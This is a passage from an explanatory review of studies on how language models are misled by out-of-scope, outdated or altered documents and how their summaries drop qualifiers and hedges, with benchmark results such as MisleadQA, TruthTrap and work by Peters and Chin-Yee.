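An entailment model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. None of these outcomes means "this agency has no rule". A score of 0.03 on 21 pairs means the model correctly identified at most about one. It must have labelled nearly all the others as agreement or conflict, although Wu and colleagues don't report how many of each. Claude Haiku's instructions defined silence explicitly, which probably accounts for part of its much better score. Haiku is also far more capable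 than the entailment model, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Summarizing a rule can remove a condition. The structured summaries reduced both gene-therapy rules to a recommendation about follow-up and left out the duration, so Claude judged that the agencies agreed. When it read the full statements, it noticed that the durations differed.

These results are preliminary. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only large language model tested, 40 of the pairs came from a single article about ulcerative colitis, and neither annotator had formal credentials in regulatory affairs. The task was also easier than in practice, because the model received both statements together. A model would otherwise have to search all of the EMA's guidance to establish that the agency has no rule on something. If a chatbot finds an FDA rule and nothing from the EMA, it has no basis for assuming either that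 Europe has the same rule or that it has none.

### Authorised health claims in 21 languages

The European Union and the United Kingdom also regulate health claims on food, such as statements about what a nutrient does for the body. In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025), Garg and Fetzer took 1,975 authorised claims from the two official registers and used GPT-4o mini to translate them into other languages. They then asked seven older models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 8B, whether the evidence supported each claim. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for average accuracy in four of the 21 languages:

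| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | 97.3–98.2% |
| English | 96.2–97.3% |
| Korean | 91.2–92.9% |
| Persian | 87.8–89.8% |

Accuracy tended to be lower in languages whose grammar differs more from that of English. Translation errors may explain some of the difference, although Garg and Fetzer translated the claims back into English and found that the meaning had mostly stayed the same.

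The high scores don't show that models can tell which claims a regulator has authorised. Every claim in the test was authorised, so a model that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. The lower score in Persian means only that models rejected more true claims. The prompt also asked about the evidence rather than legal status, which can differ between the EU and the UK. On a separate set of 9,088 English public health claims, some of them false, the models were wrong roughly 28 to 44% of the time.

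## True passages about the wrong place, date or entity

A search for tretinoin returned an accurate drug label, but for a gel with a second active ingredient. Search programs easily make this mistake because they select passages that resemble the question. A page about Nebraska's minimum wage in 1998 shares nearly all its words with a question about Nebraska's minimum wage in 1997. Checking the page for errors would not help because every statement on it is true, so the model has to compare the page's year with the year in the question.

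### Three versions of one sentence

*MisleadQA*, by Wang and colleagues, measures how often models fail to do this. It has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short passages that differ as little as possible. One question asks for the basic state minimum wage in Nebraska on 1 January 1997. In the v(s) notation, s is Nebraska on that date and s′ is Nebraska one year later:

| Passage | Date it gives | Wage it gives | In notation |
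|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 January 1997 | $4.25 | s, v(s) |
| True but out of scope | 1 January 1998 | $5.15 | s′, v(s′) |
| False but in scope | 1 January 1997 | $5.15 | s, v(s′) |

The second and third passages support the same wrong answer, $5.15, so a difference in their effects can't be due to one wrong answer being more tempting than the other. The remaining options are Nebraska's 2008 and 2025 rates and "Insufficient information", which counts as abstention.

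Of the 959 questions, 400 are about state minimum wages, 367 come from SituatedQA, and 192 are about different things that share a name, such as Ohio's two Adams Townships. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered every question under eight conditions: with no passage, with each passage alone, and with the correct passage next to each misleading one, in both orders.

Wang and colleagues count only the questions that a model answered correctly with no passage. If a model has no idea what the wage was, choosing $5.15 shows only that it read the passage. If it chose $4.25 on its own, the passage changed a correct answer. For each model and type of passage:

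lure rate = (questions where the model chooses the lure after reading the passage) / (questions it answers correctly with no passage)

Qwen3 8B answered 388 questions correctly with no passage. After reading the out-of-scope passage, it chose the lure on 71 of them, so its lure rate is 71 / 388 = 18.3%. The table gives the lure rates in percent, and the last two columns are averages over the two orders.

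| Model | Out-of-scope passage | False passage | Out-of-scope and correct | False and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3 | 63.7 | 0.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4 | 70.9 | 0.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.6 | 85.4 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1 | 77.8 | 0.1 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.4 | 77.9 | 0.6 | 20.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.8 | 76.7 | 2.4 | 18.7 |
| Average | 29.3 | 75.4 | 0.9 | 21.0 |
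| Average without OLMo 2 | 20.6 | 75.1 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 chose the lure almost as often after a true passage about the wrong scope as after a false one about the right scope, as if the date or place in the passage hardly mattered. But its lure rate fell to 2.4% when it also had the correct passage, so it can match a passage to a question when it has two to compare.

The lure rate doesn't include every answer that the out-of-scope passage made worse. On average, the models still answered correctly 56.8% of the time and abstained 12.2% of the time. Abstaining on a question the model could have answered is a failure, but a much less serious one than giving the wrong wage.

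### Adding the correct passage

The correct passage nearly eliminated the effect of the out-of-scope one because the two don't conflict. Nebraska's minimum wage was $4.25 in 1997 and $5.15 in 1998, and a model that reads both passages only has to pick the one with the right year. The false passage, however, contradicts the correct one, and nothing in the text shows which to believe.

In that case, the models chose the lure 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did. With the out-of-scope passage instead, the rates were 0.5% and 1.4%. A search program that ranks a false page first could therefore cause many wrong answers even if the right page is second. But both passages came after the question in the prompt, so the first passage was also closer to the question, and the experiment can't separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being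 closer.

These results suggest that out-of-scope passages cause errors mainly when the search misses the right one, but the risk may be greater in real searches. Each passage in *MisleadQA* is short and states its own scope, whereas a web page may mention the year only in its title or not at all. When conflicting pages misled GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in tests by Hu and colleagues, the right page was often among the search results too. The researchers checked this by first giving the model only the pages that held the answer. If it succeeded, they ran it again with the other search results included, so a failure on the second run showed that the other pages had misled it.

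### Known answers and lucky guesses

The lure rate ranged from 7.6% for SituatedQA's questions about place to 73.6% for questions about things that share a name. The type of mismatch (place or entity) can't fully explain this difference, because the minimum-wage questions about place had a lure rate of 31.0%, four times that of SituatedQA's.

How well the models knew the answers seems to matter more. The first column below is calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly without a passage. All figures are percentages averaged over the six models.

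| Questions | Correct with no passage | Lure rate, out-of-scope | Lure rate, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| SituatedQA, wrong place | 80 | 7.6 | 37.3 |
| SituatedQA, wrong date | 49 | 28.0 | 82.5 |
| Minimum wage, wrong date | 44 | 35.9 | 98.5 |
| Minimum wage, wrong place | 39 | 31.0 | 99.6 |
| Same name, wrong entity | 30 | 73.6 | 94.7 |

Guessing among the four substantive options would give 25% accuracy, so 30% is barely better than chance. A model that could reliably answer 7% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 30%, and roughly three quarters of its correct answers would be luck. When such a model is given a passage about an Adams Township with 790 people and switches to that number, it is usually replacing a guess.

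The answer in a passage about the wrong place, date or entity can be a sensible estimate for someone who is unsure. For example, minimum wages often stay the same for years, so the 1998 rate is reasonable evidence about the 1997 rate.

To remove many of the lucky guesses, Wang and colleagues reordered the options twice on 200 of the questions and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three orders. These were 62% of the ones it had originally got right. The lure rate after an out-of-scope passage fell from 27.7% to 18.4%. Without OLMo 2, the rate for the other five models was 9.5%, averaged over the three orders. This is probably a better estimate than 29.3% of how often a true passage about the wrong scope overturns an answer that a typical small model knows. False passages still misled the same five models 56.3% of the time.

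But people use retrieval mostly for questions that a model can't answer from memory, and the lure rate excludes those questions. If the only passage found for such a question is about the wrong year, the model has no remembered answer to compare it with. So none of these figures estimates how often out-of-scope passages cause wrong answers in everyday use.

### Noticing the mismatch

A model may choose the lure because it fails to detect the mismatch, or it may detect the mismatch and choose the lure anyway. To test which, Wang and colleagues used the same 200 questions and asked each model, in a separate request, whether a passage concerned the entity, time and place in the question, regardless of whether it was true.

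The models recognized all of the correct passages and 96% of the false ones as applicable; both kinds concern the right scope. But they identified only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as inapplicable, with rates from 33% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97% for Gemma 3 12B.

The researchers then checked how each model had used the out-of-scope passage in the main test, again counting only questions it could answer without a passage. Models had chosen the lure on 66.1% of the questions where they judged the passage applicable, and on 20.3% of those where they correctly judged it inapplicable. Much of the second figure comes from OLMo 2, which chose the lure on 62.3% of the questions where it had correctly judged the passage inapplicable. The other five models averaged about 12%.

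A model that recognizes a mismatch when asked may therefore still answer incorrectly. The models judged and answered in separate requests, and only the judging prompt told them to compare the entity, time and place. A model might easily overlook a date that it would check if told to, so this doesn't prove that the models saw the mismatch and ignored it.

### An instruction to use only applicable text

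As a remedy, Wang and colleagues wrote an instruction that tells the model to answer only from passages that match the exact scope of the question, not to correct those passages from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if no applicable passage settles the answer. The table shows the average results without and with the instruction, in percent.

| Passages supplied | Correct | Lure | Abstained |
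|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8 → 7.0 | 29.3 → 15.1 | 12.2 → 77.9 |
| Correct only | 98.7 → 91.3 | 0.6 → 3.1 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| Out-of-scope and correct | 98.8 → 93.8 | 0.9 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 2.0 |
| False and correct | 77.1 → 42.3 | 21.0 → 12.6 | 1.7 → 44.5 |

When the only passage provided was out of scope, the instruction halved the lure rate but also replaced nearly all the correct answers with abstentions. These abstentions complied with the instruction, which forbids answering from memory. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. A legal service that must cite a source for every claim would want the model to abstain. Someone who asks a chatbot who was prime minister of India in 2012 would rather have the answer, which most models can give from memory.

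The loss of accuracy with the correct passage is harder to justify, because the instruction permits an answer there. Abstention hardly rose when the models were given only the correct passage, so most of the lost answers became wrong ones. Accuracy fell mostly in two models, to 78% for Qwen3 8B and 81% for Qwen3 14B, while the other four stayed at 93% or above. The smaller Qwen models may have handled the longer prompt poorly, in which case larger ones would lose less accuracy.

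Wang and colleagues didn't test a gentler instruction, such as one telling the model to disregard inapplicable passages, answer from memory if it can, and say that no source supports the answer. The instruction they tested changes several things at once, so it isn't clear which part caused which effect.

The test's format also limits the conclusions. The models had to reply with a single letter, with any reasoning mode off, so they could not write "that was the 1998 rate" before choosing. Doing so might have prevented some errors. But the explicit scopes make the task easier than reading real pages, so the test could overstate or understate the problem. It also doesn't show how larger models would do.

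### A true hint about the wrong wife

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested some larger models with hints that are accurate but don't answer the question. One question is which country the first wife of the Iranian writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from, and the answer is Switzerland. The hint is that he married a German student in 1931, which is true but refers to his second marriage.

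The dataset has 1,000 such questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, with facts from Wikipedia. A language model drafted them, and two annotators checked them and replaced hints that weren't misleading enough. Nine models, all now several generations old, chose among four options with no hint, with the misleading hint, or with an explanation that contained the answer. These are the English results in percent for five of the models and the average for all nine:

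| Model | Correct, no hint | Correct, with hint | Lure, no hint | Lure, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | 25 | 20 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 44 | 18 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 26 | 21 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53 | 17 | 21 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 16 | 26 | 70 |
| Average of nine | 48 | 23 | 23 | 67 |

The Farsi averages were almost the same. With the correct explanation, average accuracy was 97% in both languages. GPT-4o resisted the hints best. However, its published figures for English with a hint are identical to those for Farsi without one, so one of the two entries is probably a mistake.

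These percentages cover all the questions, including those the models couldn't answer alone, so they aren't comparable with *MisleadQA*'s lure rates. But a fall in accuracy from 48% to 23% means that the hints spoiled at least half of the answers the models had originally got right. Size clearly didn't protect the models, since DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than Llama 3.1 8B and chose the lure more often.

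The prompt may have encouraged this. It introduced the hint with "Here is a piece of information" and offered no option to abstain. A person who didn't know about Jamalzadeh's marriages would reasonably assume that a hint about a German wife was meant to help. Some hints also concern a different property rather than a different scope. For a question about which province grows the most saffron, the hint gives saffron's place of origin. *TruthTrap* therefore tests misleadingly relevant hints more broadly, and it doesn't give separate results for mismatched dates, places or entities.

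Shafiei and colleagues also showed the models each hint on its own and asked whether it was true, false or uncertain. All the hints were true, but on average the models called only 45% of the English ones and 50% of the Farsi ones true. DeepSeek-V3 called just 36% of the English hints true, yet it chose the answer the hint suggested 77% of the time. On average, models changed their answers more often after hints they had called false or uncertain than after hints they had called true. One reason may be that the hints they called true contained only information they already had. Training models to judge the truth of a passage more accurately wouldn't solve this problem, because a model that did this perfectly would call every hint true.

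### Outdated documents and larger models

Many out-of-scope passages give recommendations that were once correct. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases where official guidance had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for instance, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The researchers gave models a short statement of the old position and counted how often models that had answered correctly without it answered wrongly with it.

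In a test on about 50 questions per model, adding a document with only a neutral heading, such as "Retrieved documentation from" a given year, turned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's into wrong ones. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 75% and 66%.

The lower rates are better evidence of a failure to notice outdated text, because a model told to prefer the document over its own knowledge is following instructions when it does so. The results are still a warning to companies, which often tell their chatbots to rely on supplied documents. When the documents were current, the models followed them in 97 to 100% of trials.

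A comparison of large and small models in all four fields found no consistent effect of size. When the models were told to follow the document, outdated medical guidance turned 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's correct answers wrong, and 85% of Qwen2.5 72B's. Software was the least affected field, at 17 to 35%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, lost 74 of its 83 originally correct medical answers. Ahmed and colleagues call that a stress test, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 would fail in ordinary use.

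The most useful experiment showed the models the same old document twice for 50 of the cases, changing only the question's date: once to a date when the document still applied and once to a date after it had lapsed. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table gave it. The smaller models improved less.

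Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty inferring from dates whether evidence still applies. But a document's age doesn't show whether it has been withdrawn, since plenty of old guidance is still in force. To recognize withdrawn guidance from the dates alone, a model must have learned about the withdrawal in training, and it may not have. Whether the problem is poor inference or missing information, a database should record when each document stops applying as well as when it was written.

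### Filtering the search

A system can also try to keep out-of-scope passages from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a search that favours recent documents on sets of one current and two outdated documents. It lowered the share of spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Without dates the gains were small, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top of the results.

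Favouring the newest page fails when the question is about the past, or when the newer page is out of scope for some other reason. Hu and colleagues give the example of the record for most Album of the Year awards. An old page lists the engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied for the most wins, which was true until February 2024. A 2026 page lists Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins, but that isn't the record across all roles. In two existing tests of changing facts, Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed just by choosing the newest. In their own test, the misleading pages are often newer. They found some of the misleading pages by changing a condition in the search, such as "worldwide" to "in the United States".

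Selecting documents by the date the question asks about is more reliable. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) tested this on French tax law, with questions that need an earlier or future version of an article. An ordinary search, with only one version of each article in its index, never returned the right one. Eleven models averaged about 3%, both with that search and with no documents. When the search used the question's date to select the version, they averaged 98.3%, which shows that these models can answer such questions almost perfectly once they have the right text. The gap doesn't measure how well models cope with a mixture of versions, because the ordinary search couldn't return the right one.

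*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found a similar result for questions about statutes. Its system extracts a date from the question and searches only the provisions in force on that date. Accuracy dropped substantially without this filter, while two very different ways of searching within the right period did about equally well.

These filters depend on reliably labelled documents. A legal database can record the dates and the state for each provision. Filtering by those labels wouldn't separate the two definitions of "denominational education" in the Education Act 2005, which are in the same section and can both be in force on the same day.

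### Altered laws

The regulations that Molfetta and colleagues rewrote, which sharply lowered the models' scores, were false statements about the right law. They therefore correspond to *MisleadQA*'s false passages, not to its out-of-scope ones. The software that made the changes used four methods:

- altering the dates when a rule takes effect or applies
- altering the jurisdiction or the exceptions
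- altering which act overrides which
- adding side information that suggests a wrong reading.

The correct answer to the question about saithe and herring depends on the new regulation covering only saithe. The altered version added the word "uniform" to the title, inserted a clause that applied the regulation to all fishing voyages, and moved the provisions on herring. None of these changes states the wrong answer, but together they make it look right.

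Altering a fifth of the documents' text lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88.4% to 35.7%, and altering all of it lowered the score to 14.8%. Molfetta and colleagues break the results down by how the two acts are related, not by type of alteration, so it isn't clear whether a false date misled the models more than a false jurisdiction did.

They argue that models trust misleading text more in law than in medicine, but their scores with altered texts support this for only some of the models (percentage correct):

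| Model | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| Mistral 14B | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8 | 11.9 |

Four of the seven models did worse in medicine. Only the two GPT-OSS models did much better in medicine, which may be related to how OpenAI trained them.

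A model that can't identify the correct version of a law could at least warn the user that something looks wrong. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested whether models can do this with regulations that change over time. On average, they flagged 78.9% of the altered provisions as wrong but correctly identified what was wrong in only 18.6%. A model that flagged every provision would score 100% on the first measure, so the second is a better guide to whether a lawyer could use a warning to work out which date or exception to check.

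## Summaries that drop the limits of a finding

Even when a model has the right document, it can lose a qualifier in its own restatement. One medical abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving their blood sugar. Most of the conditions had gone:

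| Detail | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Young people with type 2 diabetes | The same |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Not stated |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Not stated |
| Compared with | Placebo | Not stated |
| Other treatment | With or without metformin or basal insulin | Not stated |

The summary may well be true, but a doctor who reads nothing else can't tell which doses the trial tested or for how long. The example comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to see how often the summaries made broader claims than the originals.

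### Three ways to broaden a conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals and 100 from four journals that cover wider fields, including *Nature* and *Science*. They also used 100 full articles about clinical studies. Two researchers labelled the conclusions in each text as "restricted" or "generalized". A generalized conclusion has at least one of these features:

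- It is a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity such as "many" or "75%". "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
- It is in the present tense. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. The summary stated that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- It recommends an action. One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for people who already have heart disease. The summary stated that the diet "should be considered" for them.

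A third researcher, who did not know where each summary came from, relabelled 100 of the texts. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95.

Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had a generalized conclusion, including 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 from the wider journals. A faithful summary of one of these would also be broad, and any fault would lie with the scientists who wrote the abstract. The clearest test is therefore the 80 medical abstracts with only restricted conclusions. The table shows how many of these each model broadened. The "step by step" request was to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps, and the last request was to avoid introducing any inaccuracies.

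| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

With the plain request, the models broadened between 18% and 89% of the abstracts that they could have broadened. Peters and Chin-Yee report lower percentages because they divide by all 100 medical abstracts. Their main measure also subtracts the number of abstracts with generalized conclusions from the number of summaries with them. By that measure, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the request.

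Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. On the medical abstracts, the net figure rose from 31 for Llama 2 to 69 for Llama 3.3, and from 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 45 for ChatGPT-4o. But it fell to 21 for ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study. Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, although the net figure also rose, from −1 for Claude 2 to 11 and then 20 for the later versions.

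They suggest, without having tested it, that the people who rate replies during training may prefer confident, widely applicable answers. Model size may also matter. *When Less is More* (2026), a study of models that compress text, found that larger models preserved the gist better but were less sensitive to fine-grained constraints. One of its test sentences is "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin." A fluent restatement can keep the claim that the dwarves are funny without making clear who the exception is.

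### Comparison with summaries by experts

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries written for doctors by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain them, and their odds of doing so were 4.85 times those of the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

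Peters and Chin-Yee describe an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference between two shares when the outcome is common. If 20 of 100 expert summaries had a generalized conclusion, the odds would be 20 / 80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, which corresponds to about 55 of 100 model summaries, or nearly three times as many. The same applies to their statement that Llama 3.3's summaries of abstracts were 39 times more likely to be generalized. On the medical abstracts, the generalized share rose from 20% to 89%.

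The odds ratio of 4.85 also combines results from very different models. It was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Claude, which stayed closest to the abstracts, was not part of this comparison. *Journal Watch* is a high standard because its writers are experts addressing other experts. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate, so the models might do better in a comparison with press releases.

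### Is the present tense a mistake?

Critics can reasonably object that tense and generic phrasing are weak evidence of error. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that the study measures how closely a summary follows the wording of its source, not whether it misleads anyone. Abstracts in top medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write, and the discussion sections of the same articles often generalize much further. Readers expect a summary to help them make sense of a finding, so some generalization may be appropriate.

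The study's results support part of this objection. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the overgeneralizations by type for four older models, in eight combinations of model and request. In all eight, the number of summaries that broadened their source equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. This makes sense, because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations usually are too. In practice, the main measure seems to depend almost entirely on tense.

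A summary can change the tense of a finding but keep its other limits. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with less obesity-related cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary stated that it "is associated" with less cancer than non-surgical care "in adults with obesity". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as an overgeneralization, although it keeps the population and the comparison. Their measure can also miss omitted limits. "Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control" would count as restricted because it is in the past tense, even though it leaves out the dose, the duration and the patients.

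Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated much of the objection. They accept that general statements are often justified and that the public wants to know what a result means for them now. They assessed whether summaries were faithful to the source, not whether the evidence warranted the claims. If someone asks only for a summary, they argue, the model should not extend the conclusion, because the original researchers may have had good reasons for limiting it.

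That is a fair standard for a summary, but a departure from it isn't necessarily harmful. Tense matters more when the fact is likely to change. A summary that puts California's 2015 minimum wage in the present tense is false. Coffee's effect on the heart is unlikely to have changed since the trial, so the present tense matters much less. The risk is that the effect differs in people unlike those in the trial, and a summary could guard against that by describing the participants.

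Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that how much a summary removes matters less than whether the reader can recover it, and that AI tools for searching the literature should report both. By this standard, the dulaglutide summary would be less of a problem if it linked to the passage that gives the dose. But the link would help only readers who follow it, and the summary gives no sign that anything is missing.

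### How people and models interpret general statements

The objection would be much stronger if readers ignored tense. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether they do. They took 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote each in three ways, as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk…"), in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). The participants were 192 laypeople, defined as having at most a bachelor's degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each answered the same questions 50 times.

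Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Averaged over people and models, putting a conclusion in the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points, and hedging it lowered the rating by 0.30. Tense therefore has a modest effect on how broadly a finding is understood.

Groups also interpreted the same generics differently. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers 0.48 lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 higher. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands. The models' ratings suggest they associate generics with broad claims, but a rating isn't direct evidence of how a model writes summaries.

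The study also asked participants how best to word a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect:

| | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular wording | "This study suggests that XYZ is…" (64%) | "XYZ is an effective treatment" (52%) | "This study suggests that XYZ is…" (56%) |

Only 6% of people chose the plain generic, and 16% chose the past tense. This counts against the idea that readers want unqualified general statements, though the question was about a single sentence, not a whole summary. Many of the laypeople also had university degrees, so the results may not hold for the wider public.

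But the preferred wording also raises a problem for the earlier study. Llama 3.3 wrote that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing blood clots after joint replacement, and Peters and Chin-Yee counted this as an overgeneralization. Most people in the later study chose wording of the same form because it attributes the claim to one study. The earlier study's coding scheme, which is based on tense, doesn't take that attribution into account.

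### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all ten models in the 2025 study, and there is no known replication with models from late 2025 or 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three requests on the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably find the same kinds of overgeneralization. Grawitch describes this result as anecdotal, and one article is too little to show that the problem has gone away, especially since rates varied so much between models. ChatGPT-5's preference for the plain generic is weak evidence that the problem persists.

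The rates for ChatGPT-4o or Llama 3.3 are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model overgeneralizes. The method should stay useful for longer. It compares each summary with its own source, ideally with separate checks for the population, dose, date and comparison. More recent models have been tested mainly on a related problem, the loss of hedges.

### When "may" becomes "is"

A model's summary can drop a hedge such as "may" but keep qualifiers such as the dose and the patient group. Losing either a hedge or a qualifier makes a finding look more settled or more widely useful than it is. Researchers have tested more remedies for lost hedges, which is another reason to compare the two problems.

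Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to restate 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. One report gave COPD, a lung disease, as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the finding to COPD outright.

To score the results, they showed GPT-5.4 mini the original and the new version without saying which was which, and asked which expressed more certainty. They did this in both orders and counted the pair as a tie if the two verdicts were opposite. The table shows, in percent, how often the certainty changed and how often it rose. The first two columns are for findings rewritten as news and the last two for paraphrased radiology sentences.

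| Model | News: changed | News: more certain | Radiology: changed | Radiology: more certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44 | 23 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75 | 50 | 29 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 32 | 27 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75 | 49 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 | 50 | 19 | 16 |

These models are much newer than those in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, though newer versions have since been released. Most raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4 was an exception in the news task, where it lowered the certainty of about 31% of the findings and raised it for 15%. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

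The totals include slight changes that many readers would not notice. The 129 people who compared 240 of the pairs agreed only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgement somewhat better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable judge of a rather subjective question. As a rough comparison, the certainty changed in 23.9% of the news versions that people had written about the same findings. But those writers had other material and aims, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the models.

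Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times in a row. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first version. For radiology, certainty kept rising, with Claude Haiku 4.5 making 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The radiology sentences had about three times as many words that express uncertainty, so there were more for the models to drop at each step. This is a problem for systems in which one model summarizes another's summary, because the later model doesn't have the original text and can't tell that a word like "possibly" was dropped.

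Even a summary that preserves every hedge in a paper will lack those the paper left out, and papers may now hedge less than they used to. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared machine-learning papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and found 23% less hedging in the later ones. It attributes the drop to writing with AI, although a comparison over time can't rule out other changes in the field.

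### Possible or definite pneumonia

Hedges matter most where they affect what someone does next. A doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but start treatment for "pneumonia". Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often models preserve this difference. They used software to find 9,184 diagnoses and other findings in 1,200 hospital documents, each with a phrase that shows how certain the writer was. The phrases fall into five levels:

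1. certainly absent ("no evidence of")
2. probable ("likely")
3. possible ("cannot exclude")
4. undetermined ("unclear")
5. mentioned only as something to check ("rule out").

Three models, all since superseded, wrote a short summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. They did each task with a plain prompt and with a guarded prompt that told them to use only the source, add no diagnoses and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table gives the percentage of findings mentioned in the output that kept their original level.

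| Model | Clinician, plain | Clinician, guarded | Patient, plain | Patient, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 63 | 34 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 63 | 39 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 44 | 56 | 38 | 48 |

The models turned 38 to 45% of the findings they mentioned into definite statements with the plain prompt, and still did so for 24 to 40% with the guarded prompt. The patient versions did worse. This is worrying because patients are less able to check a diagnosis against the evidence.

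The models also left out many findings. With the plain prompt, Gemini's clinician summaries mentioned 50% of the findings and preserved the level of certainty for 46% of those, or about 23% of all the findings. The guarded prompt raised this to about 39%. A short summary has to omit some findings, so not all of the omissions are errors.

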